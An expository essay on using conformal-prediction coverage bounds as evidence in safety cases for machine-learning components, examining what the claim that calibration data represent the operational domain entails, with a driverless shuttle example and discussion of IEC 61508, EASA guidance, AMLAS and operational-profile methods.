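# Exchangeability and operational-domain representativeness as claims in an AI safety case

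## Coverage bounds, calibration data and safety cases

A coverage bound is a statistical guarantee that a predictive model's output fails on at most a stated share of cases, written alpha. The output is usually a prediction set (a range or list of possible answers), and it fails when the true answer lies outside the set. Many such bounds come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that treat the model as a black box and assume very little about the data. This is attractive to engineers who must argue that a system built on machine learning is safe, since nobody can work out the error rate of a large neural network from its design. But conformal prediction does assume exchangeability, which means roughly that each new case is of the same kind as the cases used to set the bound. In a laboratory, an engineer can arrange for this by shuffling the data. Once the system is on a road or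 in a hospital, exchangeability is a claim about the world that any safety argument relying on the bound has to defend.

### Setting a threshold from held-out cases

A driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian precinct might forecast where each person nearby will be in two seconds and keep clear of a circle around each forecast position. How large must the circle be for the person to end up inside it 99 times in 100?

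Split conformal prediction, the version most used in practice, answers with data that the model has never seen. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure that comes to this:

1. Train the model on one set of data and keep back a separate calibration set of n cases with known outcomes.
2. Compute a score for each calibration case, a number that says how badly the model's output fits the true outcome. For the shuttle, this is the distance in metres between the forecast position and the actual one.
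3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − alpha, round up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold. For the shuttle, that is a circle with the threshold as its radius.

With n = 999 and alpha = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the circle gets a radius of 1.8 metres, and the nine worst calibration cases fall outside it. A poor forecaster would produce larger errors and so a larger circle, perhaps too large for the bus to move at all, but the guarantee would still hold. At alpha = 0.01, the procedure also needs at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, the rank k exceeds n and the procedure returns the set of all possible answers.

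Conformal prediction can also set thresholds for alarms and safety filters. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to decide when a monitor should alert, so that the monitor misses at most a user-chosen share of cases. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), the score is the highest spill probability that a learned model of the robot's surroundings predicts for a planned action. If the robot's trajectories are exchangeable, the threshold keeps the probability of accepting an action that causes a spill at or below alpha.

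### Why exchangeability is enough

A list of cases is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable. If the new pedestrian's score and the 999 calibration scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only when it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only raise coverage, because a score equal to the threshold counts as covered. For any n, the same reasoning gives coverage of at least k/(n + 1), which the rounding in step 4 keeps at or above 1 − alpha. The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases.

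The argument assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the error distribution, but the score must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which an analyst calibrates two models and keeps whichever has the lower error on the calibration data. That choice alone invalidates the guarantee.

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Pólya's urn is the classic example. The urn starts with one red and one blue marble, and whoever draws a marble puts it back with another of the same colour. The sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12. Red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, as is the probability of blue, red, red. The order does not change the probability, so the draws are exchangeable. They are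 not independent, because drawing a red marble first raises the chance that the second is red from 1/2 to 2/3.

### The guarantee for one calibration set

The 99% coverage in the shuttle example is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the next case. An operator has only one calibration set and may use its threshold for months. The coverage of that threshold can be above or below 99%.

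Calculating how far coverage may fall below the target requires a stronger assumption. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores tie, the coverage achieved with a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The method uses only the ranks of the scores, so they can be treated as independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 990th smallest of 999 such numbers follows Beta(990, 10), which has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.003.

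Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, derives the same law in a form that is easier to compute with. In the example, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds some value e is

Σ C(999, i) · eⁱ · (1 − e)⁹⁹⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, 9.

For e = 0.01 this comes to about 46%, so a threshold with a 99% guarantee misses more than 1% of cases for nearly half of all calibration sets. The miss rate exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of calibration sets and 2% for about one in 200. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1% can use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. The 995th smallest score is the lowest rank that gives this confidence, but it makes the circle wider.

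Exchangeability alone does not give this law. Suppose the precinct's log holds exactly 1,000 encounters, and the engineer shuffles them, calibrates on the first 999 and tests on the last. The shuffle makes the encounters exchangeable, and average coverage is 99%. But once the 999 are fixed, only one encounter remains, so coverage is 0 for the one calibration set in a hundred where the circle misses the person, and 1 for the rest. *Learn then Bet* (2026) states the general result that exchangeability by itself does not ensure coverage for a fixed calibration set. A safety argument about one threshold in one fleet therefore needs the stronger assumption. Without it, the argument can only claim average coverage over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

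Even with independent draws, the guarantee is easy to misread as an estimate of how often a system is unsafe. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, consider a score that is 1 when a run of a system ends in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If the calibration set contains enough unsafe runs, the procedure returns the set {safe, unsafe}, which is always correct but uninformative. Such answers count as successes under the guarantee, so it doesn't measure how often the system is unsafe. Coppola and Mazo found this mistake in several recent papers on the safety of autonomous systems, and they recommend the ordinary confidence interval for a proportion for estimating how often something goes wrong.

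### Safety cases and operating domains

Such a bound would serve as evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of the term: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For the shuttle, the argument might open with the claim that the bus is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the engineer divides it into sub-claims, each with its own evidence. Hawkins and colleagues first separate safety inside the defined operating context from safety outside it, for instance when the bus strays beyond its route or a human driver takes over.

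The sub-claims further down concern components. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety case for automated valet parking with separate arguments that the data are appropriate, that the developers designed and trained the neural network properly, and that the tests verify it. The shuttle's coverage bound belongs at this level, where it would support a sub-claim such as "the circle contains the pedestrian in at least 99% of encounters".

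Regulators now ask for arguments of this kind. A United Nations working party adopted a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026 that requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring them after deployment. The United Nations (2026) has since notified countries of a draft regulation for approving automated vehicles, which will count as adopted unless they block it within six months.

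Sub-claims of this sort hold only under stated conditions. For road vehicles, these conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD); Hawkins and colleagues use the broader term "operational domain model" for autonomous systems of every kind. The shuttle's ODD might be paved pedestrian streets in daylight, without snow, at speeds up to 15 km/h, with adults and children present. The safety case does not cover the function once the vehicle leaves its ODD. Hawkins and colleagues advise listing children and adults separately for a shuttle of this kind, because a single entry for "people" hides differences that affect safety. Similarly, an office robot's domain model has to specify what the doors are made of, because some sensors cannot detect translucent doors. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and too many distinctions make the analysis intractable.

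An ODD can specify that children may be present without specifying how many. That information belongs in the operational profile, which records how often each kind of case occurs in real use. Under the same ODD, children might make up 5% of the people the shuttle meets in August and 30% in term time, when pupils cross the precinct on their way to school. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the top claim of an assurance case (a more general term for the same kind of argument) identify the distribution of tasks as well as the operating domain, and warns against pooling evidence whose limits of validity do not match.

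### When deployment differs from calibration

Statisticians similarly distinguish support, the set of cases that can occur, from frequency, how often each case occurs. Two populations can have the same support but very different frequencies, as with the precinct in August and in term time.

A difference of that kind is a covariate shift when it changes which inputs occur but not the outcome for a given input. Suppose the engineer calibrates the shuttle in August. Children move less predictably than adults, so with the threshold at 1.8 metres the circle misses 0.5% of adults and 10.5% of children. With children at 5% of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5%, or 1%, so the bound holds on average, though not for children alone. In term time, when children make up 30% of encounters, the overall miss rate rises to 3.5%, three and a half times what the safety case allows,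 even though neither adults nor children have changed their behaviour.

An engineer who knows both profiles can correct for this. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that weights each calibration score by how common its kind of case is in deployment relative to the calibration data, then takes the threshold from the weighted list. Here each child would get a weight of six and each adult a weight of about 0.75. The method fails if deployment contains kinds of case that are absent from the calibration data. If the August log had contained no children, for example, there would have been no child scores to weight.

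A conditional shift changes the outcome for a given input. Say the town gives pedestrians priority over the shuttle. The same people walk through the precinct in the same proportions and look the same to the cameras, but more of them now step out in front of the shuttle. Forecasts trained on their old habits go wrong more often. Comparing this year's camera images with last year's would show no difference, and weights based on who is present would not correct for the shift. Some bounds tolerate a limited mismatch between calibration and deployment, but the engineer has to justify the limit.

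The theorem behind the coverage bound applies to the population that supplied the calibration set, which in this example is people who walked through one precinct during one August, but the sub-claim in the safety case covers everyone the shuttle will meet in service. No calculation on the 999 scores can show that the two populations are alike. That is a separate empirical claim, which needs evidence from outside the theorem.

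## What the claim of representativeness contains

Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they had to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor was reliable enough. One method they used was statistical testing, in which the tester draws simulated demands (events to which the system must respond) at random from a model of how the plant will use the system, counts the failures and infers a failure probability. The inference holds only under certain conditions, and their lists of these conditions are a useful starting point for working out what "the calibration data resemble deployment" asserts.

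### Prerequisites for statistical testing

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. In Annex D of its Part 7, IEC (2000) lists five prerequisites for inferring the failure probability of a system that acts on demand:

1. The test data follow the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. Test runs are independent, so that whatever makes one run fail has no bearing on the others.
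3. The tester has an adequate way of noticing failures.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. No test case fails.

A system that fails on each demand with probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent demands without a failure. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000 this is about 5%, so 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, about 4,600 demands without a failure are needed.

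The best-known application is the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the original requirement was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the relaxed figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and the statistical tests came only after licensing. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that these tests used 5,000 simulated demands to support the 1 in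 1,000 claim.

A reactor protection system suits the method unusually well. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that it normally resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. Failures are easy to recognise because each simulated incident should end in a shutdown. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the testing from zero. The first prerequisite still has to be met, which is that the number of tests for each class of incident must be proportional to its frequency in operation.

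### Ladkin and Littlewood's criticism

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that some developers wanted to calculate a safety level by putting the hours from their operating logs into the formula.

In their main example, a client has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what the formula requires for a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour at 95% confidence. But an operating system keeps internal state while it runs, so the only plausible independent run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrived in between. That exact sequence of inputs will almost never recur. The log therefore covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, and nobody can show that future use will follow the same distribution.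 Yet the annex recommends its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

Ladkin and Littlewood set out their own prerequisites:

- Failures form a Bernoulli process, meaning a series of independent trials with a constant failure probability, or a Poisson process, its equivalent in continuous time.
- The program is deterministic, and nothing left over from earlier runs affects its output.
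- Each run starts from a defined state, or the analyst identifies and excludes every run that does not.
- The likelihood of failure stays constant over time.
- The operator detects and records every failure, including any that another failure masks.
- There is very high assurance that no unnoticed condition influenced the recorded history.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, the version Ladkin published later that year (Ladkin, 2015), adds to the list that past and future inputs must have the same distribution. The annex is less consistent. It lets developers pool experience from several sites if the software version is identical and the operational profile merely "similar". For two further calculations it prescribes different test distributions, one uniform over the input space and one that gives each property of the program an equal chance, so a data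 set that is right for one of these purposes can be wrong for another. In the mailing-list discussion *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Jones (2022) could see the logic of testing in proportion to likely use but was baffled by the equal-chance rule.

In a mailing-list thread also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, one critic replied to Ladkin and Littlewood that any model works if the data have the properties it requires, so engineers should first find out how their data are distributed. That is a reasonable first step, but studying past data cannot settle whether future use will match them. The third edition of the standard revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples, and the final vote on it closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

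### Seven claims about one calibration set

For a machine-learning component, "the calibration data resemble deployment" contains at least seven claims, and they fail in different ways.

First, the ODD has to describe real use. If the shuttle's ODD leaves out the cyclists who deliver food in the precinct every evening, the bound may be correct for the population the ODD describes and still not apply to the service. Site surveys, incident records and logs from a trial with a human driver can help show whether the ODD matches real use.

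Completeness means that the calibration set contains every relevant kind of case in the ODD. A missing kind contributes no scores, so its miss rate could be anything up to 100%. If wheelchair users make up 2% of encounters and none appear in the calibration set, a 1% bound for everyone else guarantees only about 3% overall. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating history but occasionally occurs in the new application, where it makes the software fail, although the two input distributions are otherwise the same. Evidence for completeness includes a catalogue of kinds with a count for each, and a search through service logs for cases that fit none of them.

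The proportions must match too, which is representativeness in the narrow sense. Exactly matching proportions would imply completeness, but a sample can match all the common kinds closely and still miss a rare one, so the two need separate evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the effect of a mismatch in software testing. In their example, 3,000 passed tests across five classes of demand give a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000. One class received only six tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. Six passes cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% within that class. If the class really makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 4%, which is 40 times higher. An extra 300 tests of the rare class would have kept the bound near 0.2%, even if a different class had grown by the same 10 percentage points.

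Coverage bounds weaken in a similar way. If no kind of case becomes more than six times as common, and nothing else changes, the miss rate can rise at most sixfold. When children became six times as common in term time, the shuttle's miss rate rose to 3.5%. It would have reached 6% if every miss had involved a child.

Good evidence about the proportions of different demands is hard to get before deployment. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has supported a method that takes demand scenarios from a reactor's existing risk assessment. In *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (2024), Kuball, an engineer at EDF Energy, describes tests of motor protection relays. The operational profile gave each of four protection functions a weight of 0.25, which looks more like a convention than a measured frequency. Kuball also distinguishes statistical tests, which support a figure for failure probability,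 from scenario-based tests, which give only qualitative confidence.

Even if the test set has the right cases in the right proportions, the same input may lead to a different outcome in deployment. The miss rate can then rise in every group while all the counts still match. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A log of its ordinary inputs would not have revealed the dependency. Checking whether outcomes match calls for a sample of deployment cases with their true outcomes.

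Input data alone are poor evidence here. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. One measure divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. Once the town has given pedestrians priority over the shuttle, a comparison of camera images is about as likely to find no difference as it was under the old rule. The measure is therefore close to zero, and the comparison provides almost no evidence about outcomes, however many images it includes.

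The cases must also be exchangeable at the stated unit, whether that is a frame, an encounter or a whole drive. This requirement replaces the independence of test runs in the older lists. An engineer who counts a thousand frames of the same ten people as a thousand encounters will overstate the confidence in the threshold. The ranking argument behind the bound also fails if the order of the cases matters. Records of how the data were collected and grouped are the natural evidence for exchangeability.

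The deployed system has to be the calibrated one. A threshold of 1.8 metres is the 990th smallest error of one forecaster with one set of cameras. A retrained forecaster may have a smaller average error and still exceed 1.8 metres more often. Version records and checksums can show that nothing has changed, but after a change the engineer needs new scores. Kuball reports an example involving a device that monitors strain in a reactor. Tests exposed an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which made the device miss some alarms. The engineers reconfigured it and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) reports that the planned tests at Sizewell B used a representative set of the protection equipment, so the match between the test equipment and the installed equipment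 was itself a claim.

Finally, the shuttle must operate inside the ODD, since the bound gives no guarantee beyond it. Relevant evidence includes tests of the monitor that detects snow or darkness, and service logs showing how quickly the shuttle stopped. If the monitor also withdraws the shuttle from some difficult encounters within the ODD, the engineer has to apply the same rule to the calibration set, or the calibration cases will differ from those the shuttle handles in service.

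### An example claim tree

The following tree illustrates the claim for an invented component. A camera system on the shuttle estimates the distance to the nearest person and subtracts a safety margin. Each case is an encounter with one person, from first sight to last, and its score is the largest overestimate of distance during that encounter. The threshold is the calibrated safety margin.

- C: In service, the camera system overestimates distance by more than the margin in at most 1% of encounters, on average over calibration sets.
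  - C1: The engineer computed the margin correctly, using a score fixed in advance. Evidence: an independent recalculation and a dated analysis plan.
  - C2: The calibration encounters are exchangeable with those in service.
    - C2.1: The ODD describes the precinct as people use it. Evidence: surveys in each season and at each time of day.
    - C2.2: Every relevant kind of encounter is present. Evidence: counts by age group, mobility aid, lighting and weather.
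    - C2.3: The proportions match. Evidence: the same counts from a driver-supervised trial on the route.
    - C2.4: The camera's errors are alike for like scenes. Evidence: laser measurements of true distance for a random sample of trial encounters.
    - C2.5: Encounters are exchangeable. Evidence: the sampling record, and a check for repeated people and clustered errors.
    - C2.6: Software, cameras and mountings are those used in calibration. Evidence: checksums and inspection reports.
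    - C2.7: The shuttle stops when it leaves the ODD. Evidence: track tests of the monitor and its record in the trial.
    - Side claim: C2.1 to C2.7 cover every way in which the two sets of encounters could differ enough to matter. Evidence: a structured review by people who did not build the system.

The side claim follows a pattern from Bloomfield and Rushby. In their example, a test process is sound if the means of judging test results is sound, the procedure is sound and the tested software is the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could undermine the tests, so they add that as a further claim and require evidence for it, similar to a hazard analysis. This may be the hardest entry to support for the camera system. The developer in the GPS case had tried to avoid the dependency, but the software still had it.

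### Assumptions and sub-claims

A safety case could replace everything under C2 with the footnote "assumes exchangeable data", and the notation in common use allows this. Adelard, a company that makes software for writing safety cases, defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument. An assumption may mark an uncertainty or a matter that another party will deal with. By contrast, engineers break claims down until they can attach evidence, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains. A footnote therefore gives nobody a reason to count the wheelchair users. With a sub-claim, a reviewer can see that the count is missing and ask about it.

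AI model developers face the same choice when they use an existing theorem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) allows an argument to rest on a theory from outside the case, but the case must then establish that the theory is appropriate and soundly applied. For a coverage bound, establishing that the theory is appropriate includes establishing all of C2.

Another reason to state assumptions explicitly is that doubt about them lowers the confidence an assessor can justify. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 failure-free demands support a 1 in 1,000 claim with 99% confidence only if the assumptions hold, and that the reduction caused by doubt is hard to calculate. As a rough estimate, an assessor who is 90% sure of the assumptions, and has no other grounds for the claim, can justify only about 89% confidence. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven claims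 under C2, the probability that all seven are true could be as low as 65%.

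## The view that a well-specified domain can carry the claim

Many regulators and safety engineers think a developer can establish these claims before a system enters service. To do so, the developer specifies the conditions of use and how often each will occur, collects data and checks that they match this specification, and builds the system to stop when it leaves those conditions.

One practical reason to work this way is that an authority must decide whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, when no service data exist. The method also splits a vague claim into two that people can check separately. Once the shuttle's engineers have written down that children make up 30% of encounters in term time, a reviewer can compare the calibration set with that figure, and an observer can compare the precinct with it. The first comparison needs only documents and data. The second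 is partly a prediction, but engineers can make it easier by choosing a domain they know well. Aviation has many such domains, since runways, approach paths and separation distances follow published rules.

### EASA's data objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out this approach in some detail. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) gives applicants early notice of what EASA is likely to expect when it approves a system.

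*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the operational domain (OD) from the ODD. The OD covers the conditions in which the aircraft or the whole system operates, while the ODD applies to the machine-learning component inside it. One of the paper's test cases is a neural network that advises a pilot which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has seven parameters, including the distance to the other aircraft (0 to 50,000 feet), the speeds of both, and the time until they are closest (0 to 80 seconds). Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines parameters of this kind and traces them back to the OD.

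Like the shuttle's ODD, these ranges fix the support but leave the operational profile open. Frequencies come in through the objectives on data. Under Objective DA-04, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the applicant writes quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, covering their completeness, their representativeness and the traceability of their origin. Under Objective DM-07, the applicant then verifies the data against those requirements. EASA lists "anticipated means of compliance" for this step, meaning methods it expects to accept, and three of them bear directly on a coverage bound:

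- DM-07-1 concerns completeness. The data have to cover the ODD as fully as the requirements specify. An engineer could divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the records in every combination.
- DM-07-2 concerns representativeness, which calls for data sampled "according to the right distribution".
- DM-07-5 concerns independence between the data sets, so that a model cannot score well on a test by having memorised the answers.

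The second of these is very close to what the theorem requires, provided the cases are also independent. But the applicant has to identify the right distribution. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine-learning applications, has since filled part of this gap with a grid for selecting methods to check completeness and representativeness.

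Independence between data sets is a weaker condition than independence between cases, since a data set of a thousand images from a single landing could still be independent of the other data sets. The objectives refer to training, validation and test data, so an applicant who relies on a coverage bound would need to write equivalent requirements for the calibration set.

Objective DM-08 goes further by requiring the applicant to confirm that both the data and the ODD itself are appropriate. In practice, engineers may treat the ODD as settled. *Coverage-Driven Verification* describes a process that takes the ODD and a set of simulated data as inputs. The engineer first looks for under-represented regions and mismatched distributions, using any of several statistical measures, and then checks that the data cover pairs of ODD parameters in combination, which is the subject of Objective LM-16.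 This order makes sense because coverage results mean little if the data do not represent the intended ODD. But the process only compares data with a specification, so an applicant could complete it without examining data from any real flight.

### From guidance to law

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025. The main change was in legal form. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from an advisory body of member states, record that the agency cancelled a planned new part of the aviation rules, called Part AI, in favour of "detailed specifications", a soft-law instrument that leaves more flexibility. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include rules on data.

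The proposal covered much the same subjects as the Concept Paper, which EASA had used as the basis for the rulemaking. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal offered guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also discusses the proposal's requirements for data governance.

The consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to amend the rules for individual domains (airworthiness, drones and air traffic management). At the advisory meeting, the representative of Cyprus worried that AI would advance so fast that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the work and was issuing special conditions for current technology in the meantime.

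In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. Christensen and colleagues list counterparts in the new draft for DA-03, DA-04, DM-07 and DM-08, so the draft still requires representative data, under new numbering. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described the detailed specifications as a proposal. The paper's suggested questions for regulators include how an applicant selected the data sets, whether they are representative, and how an operator will detect data drift after deployment.

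The AI Act puts a similar demand into binding law. Article 10, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", all in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties". The paragraph sets no figure for "sufficiently", and what is sufficient depends on the purpose. For a coverage bound, an engineer could reasonably read "sufficiently representative" as a limit on how far the miss rate in service may exceed alpha.

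These obligations do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable by adopting an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Aviation keeps its own procedures, but Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they adopt implementing acts on AI safety components in aircraft.

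### AMLAS and its data argument

A legal requirement for representative data still leaves the developer to write the argument that the data meet it. AMLAS, a method from the University of York whose name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, supplies a template. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages, from defining what the component must do to deploying it, and the third stage deals with data. Developers write requirements for four properties:

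- Relevance is the extent to which the data represent the operating environment and the system that will use the component.
- Completeness means that the features of concern in the operating domain, such as rain or glare, appear in the data for every class of object.
- Accuracy concerns errors that enter through measurement, processing and labelling.
- Balance means that each class has enough samples.

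The argument pattern starts from the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it. The first is that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and the evidence is a report justifying those requirements. The second is that the data meet the requirements. It divides into one claim for each of the four properties, each supported by its own validation results.

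Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for British road signs. The images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers argue for relevance by showing that the two cameras perform comparably at the same resolution, and they remove signs that do not occur on UK roads. For accuracy, they train the labelling staff and check a random sample of labels. They merge several rare wildlife warning signs into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. There are too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. A reviewer can see each decision and disagree with it.

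However, a coverage bound needs a calibration set that contains signs in the proportions drivers meet them. One requirement in the example is an equal number of samples for every sign in the highway code, but drivers meet some signs far more often than others. Suppose a calibration set contains equal numbers of speed-limit and stop signs, and the threshold misses 1.9% of the speed-limit signs and 0.1% of the stop signs. The miss rate on this set is 1%. If 90% of the signs on the road are speed-limit signs and the rest are stop signs, the miss rate in service is 0.9 × 1.9% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 1.7%.

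The data that AMLAS reserves for final verification would not be suitable for calibration either. Paterson and colleagues want the people who collect these data to think like adversaries and over-represent realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find faults, but a threshold calibrated on such cases will often be too cautious for ordinary driving, by an unknown amount. An engineer could reweight either data set to match the conditions in service, but would need an operational profile to do so.

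### A safety argument built on the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), whose co-authors include the reliability researcher Xingyu Zhao, make the profile part of the argument. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, they estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input from operation wrong. Their method has four steps:

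1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate the operational profile, which here is the probability pᵢ that an input in service falls in cell i.
3. Test the classifier on many small variations within each cell to estimate the share it gets wrong, λᵢ.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results: Σ pᵢλᵢ.

In an invented example, an underwater vehicle's camera images fall into three groups of cells. Clear water accounts for 70% of images, murky water for 25% and poor light for 5%. If the classifier gets 0.1%, 0.4% and 5% of the images in these groups wrong, respectively, the overall error rate is 0.07% + 0.10% + 0.25%, or 0.42%. Step 3 distinguishes the method from older statistical testing. Small changes to an image can make a neural network fail, and a test that uses each image only once would miss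 many such failures.

Dong and colleagues also provide templates for the safety case. For the whole system, engineers identify hazards and use fault trees, which trace a system failure back to its possible causes, to work out what error rate the component may have. For the component, the main argument is that the engineers carried out the four steps rigorously. The accuracy of the operational profile is therefore a sub-claim with its own evidence. Engineers can use the method without knowing how the classifier works inside. Dong and colleagues tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

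This comes closer than AMLAS to what a coverage bound requires, because the calculation includes the frequencies and a reviewer can question them. The error rate is also sensitive to them. If poor light rises from 5% to 15% of the underwater images and clear water falls to 60%, the error rate goes from 0.42% to 0.91%, although the classifier is no worse in any of the three conditions. More testing in step 3 would not reveal this. Dong and colleagues sensibly suggest that operators keep estimating the key parameters during operation, but part of the evidence then arrives after approval.

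### Enforcing the boundary

Real conditions can fall outside the specification, and the best reply to this objection is that the system can refuse to operate when they do. If the shuttle stops whenever it detects snow, the engineers need no calibration data on snow and no forecast of how often it will fall. They only have to show that the detector works and that the shuttle stops in time, which they can test on a track.

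The same method can repair some gaps in the data. In the earlier example, wheelchair users made up 2% of encounters, but none were in the calibration set. If the shuttle reliably recognises a wheelchair and hands control to a human driver, the bound no longer has to cover those encounters. Part of the claim is then true by design, which is an advantage over an argument that relies on prediction alone.

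Engineers can derive the domain's boundary from data as well as from expert judgement. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded operating condition is an anchor point, and a new condition gets an affinity between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer it lies to the anchors. The monitor accepts the condition if its affinity reaches a threshold, which split conformal prediction sets from held-out records and a chosen limit on the rate of false refusals. With a limit of 1% and 999 held-out records, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among those records, and on average the monitor refuses at most 1% of conditions that belong in the domain.

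But that guarantee holds only if future conditions inside the domain are exchangeable with the held-out records, so the monitor depends on a version of the claim it is meant to support. A wrong refusal does little harm if the system has a safe way to stop. Wrongly accepting a condition outside the domain is more dangerous, and the 1% budget does not limit how often this happens. The method handles these errors by narrowing the region around the anchors until it excludes every recorded example from outside the domain, but unrecorded outside conditions may still be accepted.

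Even a perfect monitor cannot control how often each kind of encounter occurs inside the ODD. Suppose that over a winter month 20% of the shuttle's encounters are in snow, 56% are with adults on clear streets and 24% are with children on clear streets. The monitor refuses the encounters in snow. Of those that remain, 70% are with adults and 30% with children, the same ratio as before, because refusing what lies outside the domain raises the share of everything inside it by the same factor. The monitor therefore cannot correct for the term-time change in the precinct. Every child the shuttle meets on a clear street in daylight is inside the ODD, so the miss rate rises to 3.5% without a single refusal.

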